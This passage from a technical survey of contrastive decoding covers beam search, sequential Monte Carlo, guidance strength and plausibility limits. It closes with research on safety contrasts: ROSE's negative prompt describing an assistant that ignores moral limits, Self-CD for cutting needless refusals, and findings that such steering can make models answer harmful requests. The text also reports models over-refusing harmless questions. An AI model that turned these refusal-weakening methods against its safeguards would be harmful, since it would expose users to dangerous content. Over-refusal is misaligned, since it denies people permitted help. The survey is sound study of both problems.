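When the better of the two strengths (α) is used for each comparison, contrastive beam search wins ten of the twelve, ties one and loses one. The loss is on HumanEval with DeepSeek-Math 7B, by three of the 164 tasks. But a user has to choose the strength before seeing the results. At a fixed α of 0.25 the method wins eight comparisons, and at 0.7 it wins seven and ties one. On GPQA, the smallest model scores 2% without any search, while guessing would score 25%. It is mostly failing to give a usable answer, so part of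 its improvement probably comes from finishing in the right format.

The contrast itself seems to help. When Tan and colleagues replaced the two sentences with neutral ones, which assigned the response to "control group one" or "control group two", the smallest model's accuracy on MATH500 was 38.0%, compared with 39.8% with no added sentences and 50.9% with the real contrast. Ordinary beam search still scored lower than the real contrast when given 24 unfinished answers instead of 16. Using the contrast takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary beam search, which takes about twice as long as plain sampling.

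The experiments don't include a comparison with ordinary token-by-token steering using the same two sentences. Without it, we can't tell whether looking further ahead improves on the simple formula, or whether any use of this contrast would have produced a similar gain. Using the contrast only to choose among 16 finished answers brought marginal gains, so applying it during writing helps. This is only partial evidence for looking ahead, because token-by-token steering also applies the contrast during writing.

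### When the correction changes the result

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the tilted distribution more faithfully, using a number that token-by-token steering already computes, the total of the adjusted probabilities at each step before renormalizing. In the two-step example, the total for the second token is 1 after A and 2.125 after B. Token-by-token steering divides by this total, which discards the information that B leads to better continuations.

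The correction keeps this information as a weight. The program writes many drafts in parallel and multiplies each draft's weight by the total at every step. From time to time it copies drafts with large weights and drops those with small ones. If 100 drafts begin with A and 100 with B, the two groups' total weights after the second step are 100 and 212.5, so B has its correct share of 68%. The result approaches the tilted distribution as the number of drafts grows. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds a training-free estimate of the future correction, computed while the model writes.

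*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) used weighted drafts to make models satisfy constraints when writing data-science code, database queries, molecules and descriptions of goals. With this method, small open-weight models outperformed models more than eight times as large. Removing the weight correction made the results worse, and the methods whose output came closest to the intended distribution over whole texts also performed best.

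That is good evidence that the correction can matter, but the constraints made early mistakes hard to recover from. If a program starts with the wrong step, there may be no valid way to finish it, whereas a model can usually return to a persona after a badly chosen word.

An experiment from May 2026 suggests the opposite. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, had a model reason about a problem several times and then write a single answer that fits all of these attempts. For each token of the answer, they multiplied the model's probabilities given each attempt and renormalized. Their decoder takes the same shortcut as token-by-token steering, but it only multiplies predictions and doesn't divide by any.

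To test the shortcut, they added a sequential correction with eight drafts, using Qwen3 8B on competitive programming problems. The weights diverged enough to trigger copying and dropping of drafts 2.7 times per problem on average, yet the programs hardly changed. For the 62 problems where both versions produced usable code, 41 pairs of programs were identical, 15 differed only in variable names or imports, and a manual review found the same logic in the other six.

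The result is reassuring for that decoder, but it is probably weaker evidence about contrasts between personas. The reasoning was already complete when the correction began, so most of what the program would do was settled. All the combined predictions were also meant to produce the same answer. A contrast instead divides by a prediction chosen to be different, and starting to answer and starting to refuse, for example, lead to very different continuations. The future correction matters when later log-ratios vary a lot between candidate tokens, and nobody in the work described here has measured that for persona prompts.

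### What the proofs about image models imply for text

In image models, guidance provably doesn't sample from the tilted distribution it aims at. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Guidance applies the contrast at every noise-removal step, and tilting a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from tilting it afterwards. Guidance tilts afterwards, but its usual justification assumes the tilt comes first.

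Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work out an example with bell curves, where the data have a variance of 2 without the label and 1 with it. At γ = 3, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5, but a standard sampler produces a variance of 0.39 if it adds fresh noise at each step and 0.25 if it doesn't. Guidance therefore narrows the distribution too much, by an amount that depends on the sampler. They also prove that, for very small steps, guidance with the sampler that adds fresh noise is equivalent to alternating an ordinary denoising step with a small random step towards a tilted version of the current noisy distribution.

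In a second example, from Chidambaram and colleagues, two classes of data never overlap. Each item belongs to its class with certainty, so tilting changes nothing at any strength. Guidance still moves samples to the edge of their class furthest from the other class. If the model's estimates contain even small errors, strong enough guidance can push samples outside the range of real data.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found an exact formula for a more realistic case, where the labelled data form several clusters and the unlabelled prediction is a single broad curve. Guidance exaggerates how each cluster differs from the average and draws samples towards one particular point, though only up to a limit. The researchers observed both effects in large image models.

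These proofs rely on added noise, which a model writing from left to right doesn't use, so their formulas don't apply to text. But text can also drift towards extreme examples. Suppose a sailor persona, the target, says "Hello, sailor" half the time and "Ahoy, sailor" the other half. The reference prompt produces each of these greetings a quarter of the time and "Hello, friend" the remaining half. Both sailor greetings have a target-to-reference probability ratio of 2, so the tilted distribution keeps them equally common at any strength.

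Token-by-token steering chooses each word without accounting for how typical the whole reply will be of the persona. "Ahoy" has a probability of 0.50 under the persona prompt and 0.25 under the reference prompt, a ratio of 2. For "Hello", the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.75, a ratio of about 0.67. The steered model starts with "Ahoy" 75% of the time at α = 1 and 90% of the time at α = 2. "Hello, sailor" is just as typical of the persona, but this shows only at the second word, after the first has been chosen. Some of the caricature in strongly steered text may therefore come from steering one token at a time rather than from the contrast between the prompts.

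*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) found that, in image generation with discrete tokens, samples can get much worse if the program doesn't renormalize the probabilities after applying guidance. The finding applies directly to text, but left-to-right models avoid the problem because the softmax renormalizes every prediction.

### Reward-weighted guidance

A contrast can reflect how the text is likely to continue if the condition describes the finished text. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) demonstrate this with molecules written as strings of characters in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*. They trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on strings that list a molecule's properties before the molecule itself. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between a token's probability with and without a given list of properties equals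 the factor by which that token multiplies the chance that the finished molecule will have them. Each ratio therefore already averages over possible continuations.

A chemist may want to trade some properties off against others without knowing which combination is best. The method draws a sample of property lists from real molecules and gives each a reward, standardized so that lists worse than average have negative values. It then computes

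new logits = ordinary logits + α × average of [reward × (logits with the property list − ordinary logits)]

The output moves toward good combinations and away from bad ones. The reward is used only at this step, so the chemist can change it without retraining the model.

Peysakhovich and Berman interpret the rule through the Q function of reinforcement learning, which gives the expected final reward for choosing a token now and letting the ordinary model write the rest. Moving probability towards tokens with a high Q value is called a policy improvement step. It is only one step because Q values measure the expected reward when the ordinary model finishes the text, but the steered model will finish it.

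The formula is also only an approximation of Q. It averages the logarithms of ratios, where Q averages the ratios, so it undervalues tokens that are excellent for some outcomes and poor for others. It also weights property lists by how common they are in the training data rather than by how likely they are given the string so far. To limit the damage from rare tokens, the method applies nucleus sampling's 95% cut-off to the ordinary prediction.

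Peysakhovich and Berman tested 24 reward functions on a scale where 0 is the ordinary model's average and 1 is the score of the best property list they could identify. These are the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Guidance with 2 property lists | 0.16 |
| Guidance with 8 property lists | 0.44 |
| Guidance with 64 property lists | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 |
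| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 |
| Asking directly for the best property list | 0.73 |

Guidance replaced several hundred steps of training, but with 64 lists it needs 65 predictions for every token. Some of reinforcement learning's lead comes from a few rewards, which it raised far above 1 by generating molecules unlike any in the training data. On the median reward function, guidance with 64 lists scored 0.56, and 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 0.59.

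Asking for the best property list did better than guidance on average, but it failed when that list combined properties that rarely occur together. On one such reward function it scored −0.14, while guidance reached about 0.60. So guidance is most useful when the user knows the trade-off but can't describe a realistic ideal. It is unknown whether guidance would work as well for ordinary prose. Peysakhovich and Berman chose molecules partly because attributes in the usual chatbot data, such as being helpful and being funny, rarely conflict.

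### Training a model on its own contrast

If the log-ratio is a reward, a developer can also train a model on it, so that the finished model needs only one prediction per token. Early versions used the contrast to produce training data. *RLCD* (2023) had a model answer under two prompts that were as alike as possible except for a word such as "harmless" or "harmful", and trained on the resulting pairs. The better prompt doesn't always produce the better answer, so *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) also used the two prompts to score the answers.

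More recent work mostly builds on on-policy self-distillation, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes for mathematical problems. One model serves as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher also gets a correct solution and assigns probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

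Giving the teacher the solution changes how it writes as well as what it knows. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) found that imitating such a teacher makes a student terse and overconfident, because a teacher that already has the answer rarely writes "wait" and checks again. Pushing the student away from the teacher has the opposite effect. When they did this to Qwen3 4B with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off, the model began to think at length anyway. Accuracy rose sharply, though not to the level it reaches with thinking switched on. The answers then kept growing until they hit the limit of 28,000 tokens, and accuracy collapsed.

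Contrasting a teacher that has seen a correct solution with one that has seen an incorrect solution mostly cancelled these changes in manner. Accuracy improved steadily in three kinds of model, and answers stayed within the length limit. Baumann and colleagues write the balanced objective with only the log-ratio as a reward and no KL penalty. Fully optimizing it would give all the probability to the token with the highest ratio, although the experiments, which used a related measure of distance, remained stable.

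Other teams have added safeguards. *RLCSD* (2026) averages over several incorrect solutions because, it reports, there are so many ways to be wrong that a single one makes a poor reference. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) caps each token's log-ratio before adding it to the teacher's prediction. Yang, Wang and Zhang steer the teacher only when the student's answer was wrong. They also train on short correct answers because the contrast sometimes made the output longer and longer.

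Training removes the need for a second prediction, but the strength normally can't be adjusted afterwards. *Visual Contrastive Self-Distillation* (2026), which contrasts a teacher that sees an image with one whose image content has been erased, keeps only the student after training. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers in image generation got around this limit in 2023 by training a single network to reproduce guided predictions at many strengths, with the strength as one of its inputs.

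Training a student to match steered predictions one token at a time does not automatically add the correction for future tokens, because the student learns the same shortcut. Yang, Liu and colleagues derive the tilted distribution as the ideal result of their training, but note that current practice credits each token only with its own log-ratio, not those of later tokens. Training that also credited each token with the later log-ratios could in principle teach a model to choose B in the two-step example, though that signal is noisier.

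Even so, an exaggerated target can work better than plain imitation. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that setting λ above 1 consistently gave better results in mathematics and programming than λ = 1. They also trained separate specialists from one 4-billion-parameter model, then merged the specialists' skills back into that model. With λ above 1, the merged model outperformed every specialist in its own field, which no other method in the comparison achieved.

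Peysakhovich and Berman found that 50 steps of training on guided predictions made later reinforcement learning much faster. Training for longer added little and eventually made the model diverge. Alternating this training with reinforcement learning was also unstable, probably because the model's predictions for given properties no longer matched the molecules it had learned to write.

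## Setting the strength and excluding implausible tokens

These methods require choosing a steering strength and a rule for excluding implausible tokens. The two choices depend on each other, because a higher strength gives rare tokens more influence.

### Why the ratio is unreliable for rare tokens

In the iron example, only three tokens could start the six-year-old's answer. A fourth could be "idx", a stray fragment of computer code, with a probability of 0.001 under the persona prompt and 0.00001 under the default prompt. Its ratio would be 100.

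| Token | Persona prompt (p) | Default prompt (q) | p/q | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 2 with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1538" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "Really" | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.75 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| "Um" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.00 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| "idx" | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0 |

At α = 2, the fragment's weight is 0.001 × 100² = 10, out of a total of about 17. This gives it a probability of 59%, compared with 0.1% under the persona prompt alone. A greedy decoder would choose it at any α above about 1.74.

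Such a high ratio may be mostly noise, because both probabilities are tiny. If the default probability were 0.00002 instead of 0.00001, the fragment's share at α = 2 would drop from 59% to 26%. Adding the same 0.00001 to the default probability of "Really" would make no visible difference. Peysakhovich and Berman give this noise as one reason for excluding rare tokens from their molecule generator.

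A plausibility limit of β = 0.1 solves this problem by excluding any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The most likely token has a probability of 0.60 under the persona prompt, so the cutoff is 0.06, which keeps "Um" and excludes the fragment. When Li and colleagues removed the limit from their GPT-2 XL experiments, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01. They ranked tokens by the ratio alone, so removing the limit would probably do less damage with a milder contrast.

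Dong and colleagues use a formula for personas that doesn't exclude implausible tokens. This may explain some of the loss in instruction following that they saw at α = 2, but they didn't test it.

### What each cut-off wrongly excludes

A cut-off can be based on the target, reference or neutral prediction. It can keep either the tokens whose probability is above a set fraction of the top token's, or a nucleus, which is the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least, for example, 95%.

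| Cut-off | Tokens kept in the iron example | What it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the top token, target prediction | "1538", "Really", "Um" | Persona words where the persona prompt has mostly failed |
| 95% nucleus, target prediction | "1538", "Really", "Um" | The same, where one token alone reaches 95% |
| 95% nucleus, reference prediction | "1538", "Really" | The words most typical of the persona |

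The usual limit, a fraction β of the top target probability, works badly when the persona prompt barely changes a confident model's predictions. Suppose the persona prompt lowers the probability of "1538" from 0.99 to 0.95 and raises that of "Um" from 0.0004 to 0.04. At α = 1, the contrast would make "Um" about four times as likely as "1538". But at β = 0.1 the limit is 0.095, which excludes "Um" whatever the value of α. The limit therefore preserves the default answer in some of the cases where a user most wants to change it. Lowering β to 0.04 would allow "Um", but it would also allow more implausible tokens elsewhere.

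A nucleus taken from the target prediction has the same fault. It also includes more rare tokens when many continuations are possible, because reaching 95% of the probability may take thousands of tokens.

Peysakhovich and Berman take their nucleus from the ordinary prediction, which is both their reference and their starting point. This keeps very small numbers out of the denominator and so prevents the unreliable ratios. It works well for molecules, where the aim is to choose among strings that are already plausible under the model. For a persona, it would often remove the wrong words. In the iron example, it excludes "Um", the most childlike of the three sensible answers, because its probability under the default prompt is only 2%.

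Methods with a separate neutral prediction can use it instead to decide which tokens to exclude. An and colleagues keep the K most likely tokens of the unsteered model, then add a fixed bonus to those that are typical of the desired style in a set of labelled texts. This excludes any word that the style needs but the unsteered model rarely uses. The decoding survey by Wang and colleagues explains that a fixed K also cuts off good words when many are possible and lets in bad ones when only one or two make sense.

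The strength can still matter when there is a cut-off. An and colleagues found that accuracy on reading levels peaked at a bonus of 1.5 logits and fell beyond it. But Peysakhovich and Berman saw no change between strengths of 2 and 8, perhaps because the best-scoring token in the nucleus was already chosen nearly every time.

### The cut-off can produce the gain by itself

In the image description tests discussed earlier, the gains credited to contrast came from the plausibility limit, as Yin, Si and Wang (2025) had already argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*.

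*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* separates the effect of the contrast from the effect of excluding implausible tokens. With plain sampling, 31.2% of the captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B mentioned something that was not in the picture. Contrasting the picture with a noisy copy, with β = 0.1, lowered the rate to 28.8%. Excluding implausible tokens without any contrast lowered it to 23.5%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 22.8%. On another model, replacing the contrast with random noise of similar size improved the captions.

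O'Brien and Lewis got a different result on arithmetic word problems. When they sampled several solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, most of the improvement came from the contrast rather than the limit. So the limit doesn't explain every gain, but a test that uses sampling still needs a run with the limit alone to separate the two effects. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using greedy decoding and no limit.

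### Scaling the strength by disagreement

A fixed strength treats every token alike. AdaCAD, the method by Wang and colleagues for questions with a document, instead computes it at each token:

α = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P is the prediction with the document, Q is the prediction without it, and M is the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q is 0 when they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no token in common.

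Averaged over four models and six sets of questions, AdaCAD's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than with no contrast and 14.2 points higher than with a fixed α = 1. The second gap is large mainly because the fixed strength did so badly. Nearly all of the 2.4-point gain came from the one set whose documents had false answers put in deliberately, where AdaCAD gained about 13 points. It gained an average of only 0.2 points across the other five sets. AdaCAD therefore looks like a good way to avoid the harm of a fixed contrast, but it helps little when a user's documents mostly agree with what the model knows.

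Other rules use more signals. Jiang and colleagues describe one called CoCoA, which combines a different measure of disagreement, the change in the model's uncertainty, and how clearly the document favours one token. Each added signal brings more settings to choose.

None of the work described here tests such rules on personas, and AdaCAD's rule seems poorly suited to them. In the original iron example, the divergence is only 0.09, and setting α to that value would lower "1538" from 60% to 56%, so it would still be the most likely answer. A small divergence usually means that no correction is necessary when the prompt contains a document, but with a persona it may mean that the prompt has failed. The rule also can't set α above 1, and Dong and colleagues often needed higher values for personas that conflict with a model's training.

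### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, use a simpler switch, which they call minimal test-time intervention. At each token, the program computes the entropy of the ordinary prediction:

H = −Σ p log p

The program applies guidance, with α = 0.5, only when H is above a threshold. To get the reference prediction, it temporarily adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text so far. This lets it reuse the computation it has already stored, so it doesn't need a second copy of the whole text.

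They tested five models that can write out long reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent without guidance, with guidance at every token, and with guidance only where H exceeds 1. The first results column gives the average over six benchmarks with greedy decoding. The second gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Six benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
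|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 61.7 / 65.2 / 69.9 | 54.2 / 48.3 / 62.9 |
| Ling-mini 2.0 | 66.8 / 67.7 / 67.2 | 60.0 / 65.0 / 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4 / 79.4 / 81.9 | 73.8 / 73.3 / 75.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.3 / 82.5 / 84.9 | 78.3 / 75.4 / 81.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.7 / 86.0 / 89.7 | 79.6 / 72.9 / 82.9 |

Selective guidance beat no guidance in all ten comparisons, while steering between 1% and 21% of tokens. Qwen3 14B took about 4,550 seconds to run five test sets with either selective guidance or no guidance, and 12,400 seconds with guidance at every token.

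The size of the gains is less certain. The largest gain under greedy decoding, for DeepSeek-R1 7B, is due in large part to a weak baseline. Without guidance, the model kept repeating itself on graduate-level science questions and scored 29%, and almost any disturbance might have stopped the repetition. On AIME, Ling-mini gained five points at a threshold of 2, where the program steered about one token in 10,000. That gain is probably due to chance, even though each score averages eight runs.

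The wording of the reference also mattered less than expected. "OUTPUT ERROR" worked best, but adding "apple" or even "OUTPUT CORRECT" worked better than no guidance. Some of the benefit must therefore come from disturbing uncertain predictions in general rather than from steering away from errors.

*SPREG* (2026) follows the same approach, using changes in entropy to predict where a chain of reasoning will go wrong. It also looks for keywords that mark the steps of an argument and intervenes less once the model has reached a stable conclusion.

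An entropy switch could miss the tokens that matter for a persona, because the model can be confident when it gives the assistant's answer instead of the persona's. The persona prediction in the iron example has an entropy of 0.90 (with natural logarithms), so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger steering but a threshold of 1 would not. If the persona prompt left "1538" at 95%, the entropy would be about 0.2 and neither threshold would trigger steering.

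### Long outputs and reasoning models

The contrast between predictions with and without a prompt probably weakens as an answer grows, because both are conditioned on the same steered text. The same could happen with personas. Once a reply has opened with "Um, my teacher said it gets super hot", the model will tend to continue in a child's voice even under the default prompt. Suppose the next childish word has a probability of 0.5 under the persona prompt and 0.4 under the default prompt. The ratio is 1.25, so α = 2 multiplies the word's weight by about 1.6, compared with 25 for "Um" at the start of the answer. Steering would then be strongest at the beginning and fade as the text itself made the default predictions more like the persona's.

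A default assistant might instead tend to drop the role after a sentence or two, which would make every word that stays in character stand out more.

Among the works described here, only Wang and colleagues measured how the divergence changes as text is generated, and they covered only the first five tokens of meeting summaries. The divergence began low and then rose, probably because most summaries open with similar phrases, so they kept α at 0.3 or higher for summaries. Their instructions asked for fewer than 50 words, so even measurements across whole summaries would tell us little about long conversations. Nobody seems to have tracked the contrast over hundreds or thousands of tokens, although the method already computes the numbers needed to do so.

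The question matters more for reasoning models, because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Constant guidance appears risky for these models, since it lowered the AIME scores of four of the five tested. Yang and colleagues think that steering confident tokens disturbs sound reasoning and that the errors build up. In one case they examined, guidance at every token led the model to repeatedly make and retract a claim. Qwen3 8B scored 73.8% on AIME without guidance, 71.7% when they steered only its confident tokens, and 78.3% when they steered only its uncertain ones. The drop from 73.8% to 71.7% is small enough to be chance.

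These tests used a reference meant to bring out errors. There is no comparable evidence for persona prompts, so it isn't known whether a developer should steer the reasoning, the final answer or both.

### Temperature

Temperature changes the effect of a given strength. At temperature T, the probability of a token is proportional to

(p × (p/q)^α)^(1/T)

Lowering T therefore amplifies the token's original probability as well as the ratio. With the three original tokens, α = 1 and T = 0.5 give "Really" 76% and "Um" 15%, while α = 2 and T = 1 give them 60% and 36%.

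Greedy decoding hides some of the damage from rare tokens. In the four-token example at α = 1, a greedy decoder never picks the code fragment, but sampling picks it about 5% of the time. If a similar fragment were equally likely at each of ten positions in an answer, 38% of answers would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the steering strengths they chose may be too high for a chatbot that samples.

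The order of the plausibility limit and the temperature also matters. The algorithm in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* applies the limit first. If a program applied the temperature first, a limit of β would act like β^T. At T = 0.5, a limit of 0.1 would act like 0.32 and exclude "Um". At T = 2, it would act like 0.01 and let in far more implausible tokens.

A user can also change the temperature of the reference prediction alone. Li and colleagues found that a high temperature made the text repetitive, because a nearly flat reference prediction no longer penalises repetition. Values from 0.5 to 1.5 worked well. They also found that sampling in proportion to the ratio, instead of searching for the highest total score, lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.85.

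I have found no systematic test of strength and temperature together for persona prompts.

### Whether a strength carries over to another model

The best evidence on whether a strength suits more than one model comes from Dong and colleagues, who tested α = 0, 1 and 2 on five models. For following instructions, α = 1 beat the other two on every model, so a strength chosen on one would have worked for the others. For chatbots with a restricted role, the best strength varied between models. The score for this task combines the share of on-topic questions answered and the share of off-topic questions refused. With the default reference, the best strength was 0 for Qwen2.5 7B, 1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 for the other three. Using α = 2, the best strength for Qwen2.5 14B, on Qwen2.5 7B would have lowered the 7B model's score from 51.8 to 37.5.

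Further training can matter as much as model size. On Wang and colleagues' questions, a fixed α = 1 lowered the accuracy of the basic Mistral 7B by more than 20 points on average, but that of its instruction-tuned version by only 2. The best strength also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues tuned α for Llama 3 8B, the best value was 0.25 for three sets of questions and 0.5 for two. The value of 1 came from earlier work on deliberately altered documents.

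Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1, and going higher only if the model still ignores the prompt. This advice is sensible, but a developer should check it on each new model, because none of these works tunes a strength finely on one model and then measures the loss from using it on another. Researchers have examined the plausibility limit even less, since most later work keeps Li and colleagues' value of 0.1.

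A strength setting copied from a paper can also fail when used in a different formula. Yang and colleagues' usual guidance setting of 1.5, which is α = 0.5 here, gave Ling-mini 65% on AIME when applied at every token. When they used 1.5 in p / q^1.5, a formula found in some papers on contrastive decoding, accuracy fell to 3%. If two tokens each have the same probability under both conditions, that formula gives the less likely token more weight.

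## Contrasting safe and unsafe instructions to make a model safer

Developers make chatbots refuse harmful requests mainly through training, and often add a system prompt that asks for safe answers, but some harmful requests still succeed. From 2024, several teams tried to reduce these failures by contrasting the same model's predictions under two prompts, one asking for safe behaviour and the other inviting unsafe behaviour. They reported large gains, mostly on models with little safety training. But in another team's 2026 re-test, one of these methods made two newer models refuse fewer harmful requests.

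### Subtracting a prompt that invites bad behaviour

*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced reverse prompt contrastive decoding, or ROSE. The target condition is the safety prompt Meta wrote for Llama 2, which asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers without harmful content. The reference is a negative prompt describing a dishonest assistant that obeys every command, ignores moral and legal constraints, and feels free to give false information.

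Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakly trained model refuses to explain how to make a bomb 40% of the time under the safety prompt and 10% under the reverse prompt. Contrasting the two prompts at α = 1 raises its refusal rate to 80%.

Zhong and colleagues multiply the reverse prompt's logits by 0.5 before subtracting them. As in PromptCD, this is equivalent to α = 1 at double the temperature. For multiple-choice tests, they used a multiplier of 0.7, equivalent to α = 2.3. Results got worse with a multiplier of 1.1. ROSE has no plausibility limit, and the experiments used greedy decoding.

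ROSE raised the share of harmless responses to two sets of dangerous questions by 7.5 to 14 percentage points for Alpaca 7B and 13B, which were tuned to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe. ChatGPT judged the responses, and human judges broadly agreed with it on one of the sets.

The safety prompt increased harmless responses much more than the subtraction did. Without a system prompt, Alpaca 7B responded harmlessly to 25% of the questions in one set. The safety prompt raised this to 69%, and adding ROSE's subtraction raised it to 76.5%.

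The reverse prompt didn't always need to describe bad behaviour. On CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test of responsible conduct, ROSE raised Alpaca 7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. When the reverse prompt instead described a pineapple-scented juggler, accuracy still rose to 71.7%, an increase about four-fifths as large. On SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, the nonsense prompt gave no improvement.

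Gains were uneven on models that already had safety training. On CValues, ROSE added 3.7 points for Llama 2 7B chat but only 0.1 for Qwen-chat 7B. Zhong and colleagues compared several reverse prompts and found that ROSE helped most with the prompts that did the most damage when used alone.

### Subtracting the safety prompt to reduce needless refusals

Safety training and safety prompts can also make a model refuse harmless questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly individual words influenced two models' classification of questions as safe or unsafe. Words such as "kill" had about as much influence in harmless questions as in dangerous ones, and adding a safety prompt increased their influence.

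Their remedy, Self-Contrastive Decoding or Self-CD, compares predictions with and without the safety prompt:

new logits = safety-prompt logits − r × (safety-prompt logits − plain logits)

At r = 1, this returns the plain prediction. Shi and colleagues used r = 2.5, which equals

plain logits + 1.5 × (plain logits − safety-prompt logits)

Self-CD is the common formula with α = 1.5, the plain prediction as the target and the prediction with the safety prompt as the reference. It pushes the model away from refusal, whereas ROSE is meant to push it towards refusal.

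On the harmless questions in XSTest, a standard test of needless refusals, Llama 2 7B chat refused 54.4% with the safety prompt, 38.0% without it and 10.0% with Self-CD. Across eight models, about half of the reduction in refusals from the safety prompt to Self-CD came from leaving out the prompt. On a second test, which Shi and colleagues built, this accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction.

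The 10.0% figure is also probably optimistic, because Shi and colleagues compared six values of r on XSTest itself. At the neighbouring values of 2 and 3, Llama 2 7B had refusal rates of 19.2% and 17.2%. A user who chose r using other questions might not do as well.

The method cannot distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones. In a made-up example, the safety prompt raises the probability of refusal from 0.40 to 0.60 for a harmless question, and from 0.95 to 0.99 for a dangerous one. Self-CD lowers the probability of refusal to 0.16 for the harmless question and 0.61 for the dangerous one. A greedy decoder would answer the harmless question and refuse the dangerous one, as intended, but a chatbot that samples would answer the dangerous question 39% of the time.

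Using greedy decoding, Shi and colleagues compared four models' responses to dangerous questions and found that the responses with Self-CD were nearly as harmless as the original ones. That is reassuring for greedy decoding but doesn't show that the method is safe with sampling.

*Please refuse to answer me!*, a paper from April 2026, argues that always strengthening refusal, as ROSE does, cannot reduce needless refusals, and that always weakening it, as Self-CD does, cannot keep the model safe. It proposes an adaptive contrast instead of a fixed direction. The persona experiments showed a similar trade-off, since a default reference prompt made chatbots refuse both off-topic and legitimate questions more often.

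### Learning the two prompts

Handwritten prompts may not produce the strongest possible difference, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learn both prompts by optimisation in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*. Their method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, uses soft prompts, which are sequences of numbers that enter the model in place of words and need not match any actual words. Optimisation changes only these numbers, not the model's parameters.

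They first had ChatGPT write 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. A model without safety training then replied to each instruction three times, under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt, and ChatGPT labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer. For the safeguarding prompt, training minimises the sum of three terms, averaged over the tokens of the replies:

−log P(refusal | harmful instruction)

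−log (1 − P(answer | harmful instruction))

−log P(reply | harmless instruction)

The first term makes refusals to harmful instructions more likely, and the second makes answers to them less likely. The adversarial prompt swaps refusals and answers in these two terms. Both prompts share the third term, which is meant to prevent mistaken refusals. It should also keep the two predictions similar on harmless questions, so there is little difference to amplify.

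As in ROSE, the final step subtracts half the adversarial prompt's logits from the safeguarding prompt's, with greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of responses that ChatGPT judged harmless, averaged over five sets of 100 harmful requests. The first three methods use a handwritten safety prompt.

| Model | Safety prompt alone | Contrast with no prompt | Contrast with a handwritten opposite | Learned prompts |
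|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom 7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco 7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

The learned prompts helped the weakly trained models most. They added about 42 points for the uncensored Llama 2, but only about 5 for Vicuna and Mistral, which were already fairly safe. A handwritten opposite prompt, the closest equivalent to ROSE, did no better on average than using no reference prompt.

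Much of the improvement seems to come from the safeguarding prompt. On three of the test sets, the uncensored Llama 3 responded harmlessly in 97% to 98% of cases with this prompt and an empty reference, compared with 98% to 100% with the full method. The adversarial prompt mattered more for the uncensored Llama 2, where replacing it with an empty reference lowered the share of harmless responses on one set from 95% to 68%.

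The contrast also needs a target prompt that makes the model reasonably safe. When the target prompt was empty and the reference was the adversarial prompt, only 10% to 23% of responses were harmless. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrast was weak because both predictions were unsafe.

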